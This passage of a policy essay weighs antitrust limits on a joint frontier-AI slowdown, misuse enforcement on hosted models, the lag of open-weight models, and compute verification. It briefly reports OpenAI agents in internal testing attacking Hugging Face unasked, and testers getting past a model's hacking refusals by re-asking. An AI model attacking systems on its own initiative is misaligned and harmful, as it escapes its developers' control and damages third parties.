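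The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could not consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The ruling therefore didn't depend on whether the engineers were lying about safety. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. This reasoning is a problem for AI developers, because their argument for a joint pause is that competition makes them careless.

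Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI companies that agree to slow down, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with them. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

The developers don't have to lose in court for the law to deter them. Felstead describes what a company's chief lawyer would have to consider: years of litigation, class actions, damages at three times the actual harm, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't. In the two-lab game from the discussion of competition, each lab gained 10 if both were careful instead of fast. If a lab has a probability $q$ of losing an antitrust case, and the harm to its customers is $D$, the pact is worth signing only if

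$$10 > 3qD.$$

If the chance of losing is 20 percent, the gain disappears once $D$ exceeds about 17, or a sixth of the prize for winning the race.

The law also prevents competitors from enforcing a slowdown by contract. In that game, a penalty above 18.5 made caution the best choice whatever the rival did, and two labs could in principle write such a penalty into a contract. But a court won't enforce a penalty for breaking a promise that the Sherman Act prohibits. Competitors can't enforce a slowdown partly because the state won't enforce their agreement, and the state could change that.

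### Sharing findings, setting standards and delaying training

Sharing safety findings is the least risky form of cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents this as a useful template for AI companies that want to warn one another about vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents. The statement didn't cover information about prices, output, costs or strategic plans, but a safety warning can contain some of that. For example, a lab that reports that its unreleased model can escape from a certain test environment also tells rivals how capable the model is.

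Fear of antitrust law may be deterring even harmless exchanges between competitors. Just Security gives the example of adversarial distillation, in which another developer trains its model on the answers of an American company's model. The American companies all had a reason to stop this but did not coordinate a response.

A common testing standard is somewhat riskier, though a court would normally assess it under the rule of reason. The companies could argue that the standard benefits competition because customers can't judge safety for themselves and will buy more from an industry with credible tests. But established companies could write the standard to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel conduit for electrical wiring had helped pack a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down plastic conduit by four votes. The steel maker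 said plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's verdict against the steel maker stand.

Jointly delaying training is the hard case. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

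- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so it resembles a joint restraint.
- If they all sign a formal agreement to pause, a court may well treat it as a per se violation.

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit in advance, notify one another, allow verification and punish defectors. The same steps would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow capability development together, which is legally dangerous, with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Existing law partly protects joint research, but that does little for a slowdown, because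 companies that set their own timetables haven't agreed to slow down.

European law is no easier on such agreements. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices. The treaty does allow restrictions that promote technical progress, if they are indispensable, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and don't eliminate competition. A pause that included every leading developer would be hard to reconcile with the last condition.

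### The request for a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded at an event in Washington, without naming Anthropic. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion, and he objected to the combination of the two requests. Regulation would keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let existing companies stop competing with one another.

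Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that Ferguson had called competition among the developers of language models "pretty ferocious" in August. If he thinks the market is working that well, he has a reason not to let its leaders agree to slow down.

Other officials were less hostile but saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

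These replies are probably right about conversations, but they don't address the harder question of whether the companies may agree to delay a model. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" invited this confusion, because companies hardly need a waiver just to exchange warnings, and the phrase understates an agreement on how fast to develop AI. The request was clearer by October. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

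### Four ways round the problem

| Route | What it needs | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A law that binds every frontier developer | A majority in Congress large enough to pass it, and to override a veto if necessary | Bills pending, none enacted |
| A statutory exemption for agreements | The same | A narrow bill pending, mainly about sharing information |
| Advance review by the antitrust agencies | A detailed proposal from the companies and a willing agency | No known approval of a joint slowdown |
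| Parallel action without agreement | No permission, but companies must be able to see what their rivals are doing | Available already; companies have paused separately |

Felstead considers a binding law the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, developers who stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. So antitrust law prevents AI companies from agreeing to slow down but lets them jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. This part of the impracticality argument is therefore more a reason to regulate than a reason to give up on regulation.

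The FRONTIER Act offers a partial solution. It would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would suit an emergency better than a steady slowdown, because the danger would have to be imminent. In September, the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the end of November, the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it.

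The main proposal for an exemption comes from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts to steal models. A company relying on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct, according to PolicyRisk's summary. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) adds that companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal.

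In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a related amendment to the defence bill that went further. Its text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covers companies that coordinate strategies to reduce security risks "via delaying", and pacing would need a similar provision. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But on 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that the essay had still led to no new laws.

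Congress has made exceptions of this kind before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The act shows that an antitrust exemption can require government supervision, but officials would have to stretch it to cover an agreement to produce less, because it is about producing more in an emergency.

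Companies that want advance review describe their plan to the Justice Department or the FTC, which says whether it would object. This often takes months, a long time when the labs racing each other are a few months apart. A favourable answer also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, though a court may find it persuasive. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, Woodward said in September that no frontier lab had asked for a meeting and that his department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance.

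Antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. One doubted that an agency could approve an agreement by weighing safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably rules that out. If so, guidance can settle which safety findings companies may share but can't make a joint pause legal.

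Competitors can slow down in parallel without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests this could work if each firm can see the other's progress, which embedded evaluators could make possible. But an evaluator who works inside two labs should publish findings and not carry private messages about timing between them, because the labs could reach an agreement through those messages.

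Public offers carry some risk too. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used a call with stock analysts to tell its only rival how the two could end a price war. Anthropic's statement that it would pause if others did is far vaguer and concerns safety instead of price. Still, the more exact a company's terms are, the more its statement looks like an offer to collude, while vague terms make it harder for rivals to know what they are matching.

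### The "AI cartel" objection

Ferguson's suspicion is part of a wider objection about regulatory capture, which is that the leading companies will shape the rules to shut out smaller competitors and the developers of open-weight models. David Sacks called Amodei's November proposals obvious capture because audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The arithmetic partly supports him, since compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

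The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds a financial motive for a joint slowdown. Developers spend enormous sums on training because they would otherwise fall behind, so slowing down together would let them save money without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. The article describes the companies as "not exactly profitable", which fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, since Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters.

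Its best argument is a comparison with the railways. Railway cartels lobbied for laws that required companies to publish their rates, ostensibly to prevent unfair discounts. Published rates also let cartel members see when one of them was secretly undercutting the rest. Embedded evaluators could likewise help AI companies that had agreed to hold back see when one of them was breaking the agreement. We also can't infer a company's motive from its willingness to sign, because companies would find a cheaper race attractive whether or not it was safer.

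Critics also suspect that the real targets are open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that these models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the magazine that the companies' safety concerns were often genuine but that cheaper rivals also threatened their business. Open models can also help with safety. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on Anthropic's models interfered with the work.

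In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want the head of the leading company to decide how fast the whole industry moves. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines, whereas an evaluator at Anthropic is there by invitation. Such evaluators would also earn far less than the engineers around them, so they might apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He wants more government enforcement, so he disagrees with people who think AI can't be regulated.

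Capture is a bigger threat to rules meant to make AI safer than to the aim of slowing frontier development. A cartel that restricted output would still slow development, though at its customers' expense. With safety rules, the companies could support the parts that burden their rivals and weaken the parts that restrain themselves.

### Small firms and independent evaluators

Amodei has replied that regulation can entrench companies or constrain them, depending on its content. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he said Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The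 FRONTIER Act also scales its duties to a company's resources.

These thresholds would exempt small custom models, which largely resolves Sacks's complaint about them, but the charge of a cartel remains. The American Conservative notes that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, limited his 1930s plan for industrial cartels to firms with at least 50 employees. Exempting small firms keeps the cost of entry down, but large firms can still collude.

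Exemptions also reduce safety, because a small company may modify a powerful open model and remove its safeguards. A rule can harm open-weight developers even without mentioning them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, which a developer can't do once others have the weights. To protect open models, legislators would have to write a different duty for them, such as stricter testing before publication.

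Independence is easier to write into law. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's framework would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Having an outsider assign evaluators is better than letting companies pick their own, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job at the company later, so a law would also need a waiting period before they could take one.

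### How to recognise capture

If the leading companies had captured a regulator, other companies would, over time, stop growing just short of the threshold or sell themselves to a larger developer when they reached it. The regulator would penalise newcomers but never block a major release. Evaluators would regularly move to the companies they had assessed. During a joint slowdown, prices for existing models would rise and spending on training would fall, with no matching increase in safety work. A genuine safety pause should instead move staff and chips to testing and security, which an evaluator with access to the companies' records could check.

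None of this evidence exists yet for a federal licensing or pacing regime, because Congress hasn't created one. The companies' drafts and public statements are all that can be compared so far. Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill under which the government could block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws.

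Less than four weeks after Baker Botts described that draft, Amodei published an essay that asked for considerably more, including the power to block training and a federal minimum that states could exceed. He may have changed his mind, and Baker Botts describes the draft as early. If Anthropic now rewrites the bill to match the essay, that will count against the charge of capture, but critics will have good evidence for the charge if its lobbyists keep promoting the weaker text.

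## Whether users and copied models can be regulated

Most of the rules and promises discussed so far bind a handful of developers. The fourth premise of the impracticality argument is about everybody else. It holds that users are too numerous to police and that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Each half is true of some users, but the premise treats three quite different situations as one:

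| | Who can observe the use | Who can refuse it | Who can face punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person using a model that a company hosts | The company, if it keeps records | The company | The user, if police can identify and reach them |
| A business with a model in its product | Its staff, its customers and any regulator that looks; the model's supplier sees only part | The supplier, an app store or the business itself | The business, which usually has an address and assets |
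| A person running a downloaded open-weight model | Nobody else, until the results leave the computer | Nobody, unless the person rents the computer | The person, if the results lead police back to them |

### Users of hosted models

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude, the request goes to the company's servers, so the company can check it before the model answers. Software does most of this checking. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise things like a request for help with a dangerous virus, block some requests and flag others. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators also get leads from enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They then study the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts.

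The number of users is therefore a smaller problem than the premise suggests. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to study. OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Some of the people the companies caught were serious opponents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. Others were careless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that members of a Cambodian romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer"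 when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

The bans often came late. The Russian group had already copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI banned an Iranian operation that had placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented bylines since July 2025.

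Banned users can also return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. A classifier had blocked one request on the platform for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's operator was back within days of the ban and was soon using subscriptions under new identities.

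If an operator works for $a$ days before each ban and needs $b$ days to get back in, it has access for this share of the time:

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A user who is banned after 30 days each time and takes 3 days to return has access 91 percent of the time. If better identity checks raised the return time to 60 days, that share would fall to 33 percent. Bans are therefore much more effective when the company knows who its customers are.

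Identity checks don't stop criminals from using stolen accounts, though. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using other customers' API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. The hacker's requests were mixed in with the owners'. Criminals can also steal a verified identity while somebody is creating it. One group sent its victims to a fake page that passed their details through a real identity check at another online service, then took over the verified session.

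A classifier also can't reliably detect what a user intends. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, work that could produce painkillers or poisons, and its classifier let most of it through by design. Anthropic concluded that it should offer the most advanced biological help only to vetted users, and that it needs to retain some data to spot misuse. Honest users would lose some privacy, which would most harm people who have good reason to hide from their own government.

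When one company refuses a request, the user may also turn to another. A user whose account was linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider effort had hundreds of staff and ran AI models on its own machines.

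The companies' reports are good evidence that a host can find and interrupt misuse, including by states, but nobody knows what proportion of misuse the companies catch, because they can count only the cases they find. OpenAI couldn't confirm how much money the Cambodian scammers had made. A company also can't arrest anyone. It can pass what it knows to the police, but they may have no way to reach a suspect in Russia or Cambodia.

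### Businesses that deploy a model

Governments have more leverage over businesses. A use-based rule places duties on anyone who uses AI for a certain purpose, such as screening job applicants, whichever model they use. The European Union's postponed duties for high-risk systems are partly use-based. Liability instead lets people who have been harmed sue for compensation.

Ordinary liability law already covers some of these cases, and applying it does not require legislators to understand language models. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

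Use-based rules can still fail when nobody enforces them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have the tools audited for bias every year and publish the results. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and his colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider couldn't tell an exempt employer from one that was ignoring the rule. These employers were all easy to find, so the number of users was less of an obstacle than a loosely drafted rule and a city agency that relied mainly on complaints.

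Liability has a similar weakness, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, let alone prove that it was faulty. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, address the problem of proof. They treat software as a product and allow a court to presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely.

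A business that sets out to deceive is harder to control. Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human singles. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. The apps also had a component that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and the studio could hide its outside payment system during the review. Anthropic and the app stores each saw only part of the scheme, which is a good reason to require model suppliers and app stores to share what they find, as Anthropic did voluntarily in this case.

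### How far an existing ban reaches

Some harmful uses of AI are already crimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan give identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material as examples. American law also bans obscene images of children even when no real child appears in them. These images are a useful test of whether users can be regulated, because people can produce them in private with open-weight models.

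In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making such images using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account for sending some of the images, which according to prosecutors went to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

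Police have also found people who bought this material. That same month, Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation that began with a Danish man's website, where users around the world paid a small sum to access AI-generated images. Investigators had identified 273 suspects.

But the ban has not kept the material scarce. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Enforcement works best when somebody sends, sells or posts an image, because other people and companies can then see it. It hardly reaches someone who makes images at home and never shares them. The law can still do a good deal, since distribution causes much of the harm, but the same would not be true of a weapon that somebody could design in private and use once.

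### People who run their own copy

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file and pass it on. A court can order the developer to take the file down, but the copies on other people's computers will remain. Nobody could withdraw such a model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

The usual safeguards also stop working on copied models. Classifiers, usage monitoring and account bans run on the host's servers and aren't part of the model file. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training is stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. Removing it isn't always necessary. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by asking again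 a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped with offensive hacking without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

This part of the premise is right, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its built-in rules bind only people who choose to keep them. How much that matters depends on what open models can do.

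Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, the forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests and concludes that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the true lag could be nearer eight months.

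AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

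The same gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it seems to have narrowed. But Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and put the lag on hacking at six to seven months. AISI also cautioned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### What a few months are worth

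A rule that binds only the leading closed models can keep a new dangerous ability under supervision for roughly the length of the lag, $L$. After that, people can get the ability from an open model. If the rule also delays the closed model's release by $d$ months, and open developers don't slow down, only

$$L-d$$

months remain between the closed model's release and an open equivalent. With a four-month lag and a three-month review, that is one month. The review isn't wasted if the developer lets banks, hospitals and software makers use the model in the meantime to find their own weaknesses. The remaining period would also be longer if open developers depend on copying the answers of released closed models, since a delay would then hold them up as well.

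The months of lag are useful only to people who can act within them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A longer lag would help here only if Mozilla used it to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A hospital with old equipment might not finish its repairs even in seven months. Some sceptics of regulation would put most of the effort into this kind of preparation.

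Open models also help defenders, because organisations can run them privately on their own machines and no supplier can withdraw them. Tang Jie, the founder of the company behind the GLM models, argues that security comes from broad access, according to TechCentral. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar case in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He is probably right about hospitals, but less so about browsers and cloud services, whose makers can update them for everyone in days.

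### Regulating the companies in between

No law needs perfect compliance to be worth having. Laws against fraud have never ended fraud, but few people conclude that fraud should be legal. This reply to the premise is good for scams but much weaker for an engineered pandemic, where one successful attempt could outweigh thousands of prevented ones.

A government can also regulate the model hosts, app stores and cloud providers that users depend on, rather than dealing with users one by one. Cloud providers, which rent out computers, matter even for open-weight models, because the largest of these models need far more powerful hardware than most people own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Combined with the four-month lag, that suggests a new ability is available only on closed developers' servers for about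 four months, then requires large rented or purchased machines for up to eight more before it can run on a home computer. These figures are averages from general benchmarks, so a particular dangerous ability could reach home computers faster or more slowly.

A cloud provider can check who is renting its machines, but it usually can't see what the customer asks a model to do. A criminal group or a foreign government can avoid those checks by buying its own servers. Price won't deter many people either. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models that did as well or better.

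Most people seem to use hosted services. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and nothing comparable exists for models that people run themselves. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models accounted for 11 percent of businesses' language-model use in 2025. Menlo is an Anthropic investor, and the figure predates the strongest open models of 2026. It probably also overstates how many businesses use models without a host, because many run open models through a cloud service.

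Rules for hosts can therefore reach most users, but the most dangerous users have the strongest reason to leave those hosts. One reason is that hosted models may refuse their requests. Anthropic saw the covert biology platform begin using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Strict rules for hosts would still stop people who are lazy, impulsive or technically unskilled, and the case of the scammer who asked ChatGPT about his taxes suggests there are many such people.

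### Models or uses

People who think governments should regulate AI disagree about whether to regulate the models or how people use them. The debate matters for the fourth premise because a government that can't control every user might control the developers instead.

The best case for regulating uses is that the same model can help one person design a painkiller and another design a poison. A rule about poison restricts only the second person, unlike a rule about the model, which restricts both. Judges and inspectors already understand fraud, discrimination and negligence, so lawmakers need to know less about AI. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, supporters think this approach protects innovation, because developers can experiment without first getting a licence or meeting detailed technical standards. It also works to some extent on open models, since using a downloaded model to commit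 fraud is still illegal.

Supporters of regulating models answer that punishment comes too late for some harms. A person who causes a pandemic can't compensate the victims, and may not care about going to prison. A few developers are also much easier to supervise than millions of users, and if developers pay for compliance, everyone else can use AI more freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating developers as whole companies, accept part of this argument. They point out that use-based rules can be as burdensome as rules about models, and that the cost of complying may discourage businesses from adopting AI.

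Recent events have made another argument for regulating development much stronger. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested inside the company. No customer had asked them to attack, so a rule about how customers use AI would not have applied.

For most everyday harms, the case for regulating uses seems better, provided that somebody enforces the rules. For rare, irreversible harms, a government has to act before the model spreads, which for an open-weight model means before publication. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models. An American law requiring developers to test such models before publication would not be enough on its own, because Chinese companies make GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi. Control over copied models therefore depends largely on whether China would impose a similar rule, and on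 whether each country could check that the other was enforcing it.

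## Whether training can be detected and rival states held to an agreement

The fifth premise of the impracticality argument is that rules in one state move development to others, and that no state can check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Foreign open-weight models are one example of this problem. The claim about checking is the weaker of the two, because outsiders can already see physical traces of large training runs, and engineers have plausible designs for most of the verification tools that are still missing. Persuading the United States and China to use those tools is much harder.

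### Why a frontier training run is hard to hide

Frontier training needs huge data centres, so it is much harder to hide than ordinary software work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, named four properties that make computing power easier for governments to control than data or algorithms:

- It is detectable, because big training runs need big data centres with unusual amounts of power and cooling.
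- It is excludable. A government can keep a chip from somebody, whereas it can hardly stop people from copying a file or learning an idea.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and know how fast each one works.
- Its supply is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

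Suppose a training run takes $C$ operations, each chip performs $e$ operations a second in practice, and the developer wants to finish in $t$ seconds. The number of chips it needs is

$$n = \frac{C}{e\,t}.$$

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second on such work, so a developer would need about 145,000 of them to finish in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including networking and cooling, the chips would draw 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American homes.

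A state that wanted to cheat could use fewer chips for longer. With a tenth as many chips, it would need only 20 megawatts, which is much easier to hide, but the run would take almost three years. In an open race, the model would be out of date by then. Under an agreement to slow down, it might not be, because everyone else would be moving slowly too. A patient cheat can therefore gain more when the agreement works better.

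### What each method can show

Verification means ways for one party to an agreement to check that another is keeping it. The main methods differ in what they reveal and in how much of the equipment exists:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns how many advanced chips | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing | Only in pieces, such as export licences and company records |
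| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and, with good logs, what they did | Sites nobody declared | Technically possible, but no treaty gives inspectors access |
| Satellite and power monitoring | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much power it uses | Whether it is training a model or serving customers | Yes |
| Mechanisms on the chip | Where a chip is, or what kind of work it did | Chips that somebody has tampered with, and older chips | Simple location checks do; the rest is mostly research |
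| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, including research that needs few chips | Projects whose staff are afraid to talk | Partly |

Satellite monitoring is the most mature detection method. Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest data centres from permits and satellite pictures of their cooling equipment, and a government with spy satellites can presumably do better. But 200 megawatts is a small load in a country with China's industry, and a smelter can use more. Inspectors can use satellite pictures as grounds for questions, but this helps only if someone is required to answer.

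Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that inspectors check a random sample against the owner's records. If a fraction $f$ of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors sample $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

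$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1 percent of a country's registered chips are being used to break the agreement, inspecting a random sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, so a complete register matters more than a large inspection team.

Location checks are the simplest mechanism on the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the signal travels at speed $v$ and the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip can be no further away than

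$$d = \frac{vt}{2}.$$

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it, since the signal has to go there and back. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another machine in Singapore. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it would not catch smugglers, who would leave it off.

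*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, examines a more ambitious idea, which is to build chips that communicate quickly only within a small fixed group. Such groups could still serve customers, but a training run across thousands of them would be very slow.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, concludes that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several of these systems at once. But the report warns that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

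The premise is therefore wrong if it means that verification is impossible in principle. Today a government could probably find another state's largest data centres but could not prove what they were being used for. Developing a way to prove it would take some years of engineering, which governments could start before they reach any agreement.

### How a state could cheat

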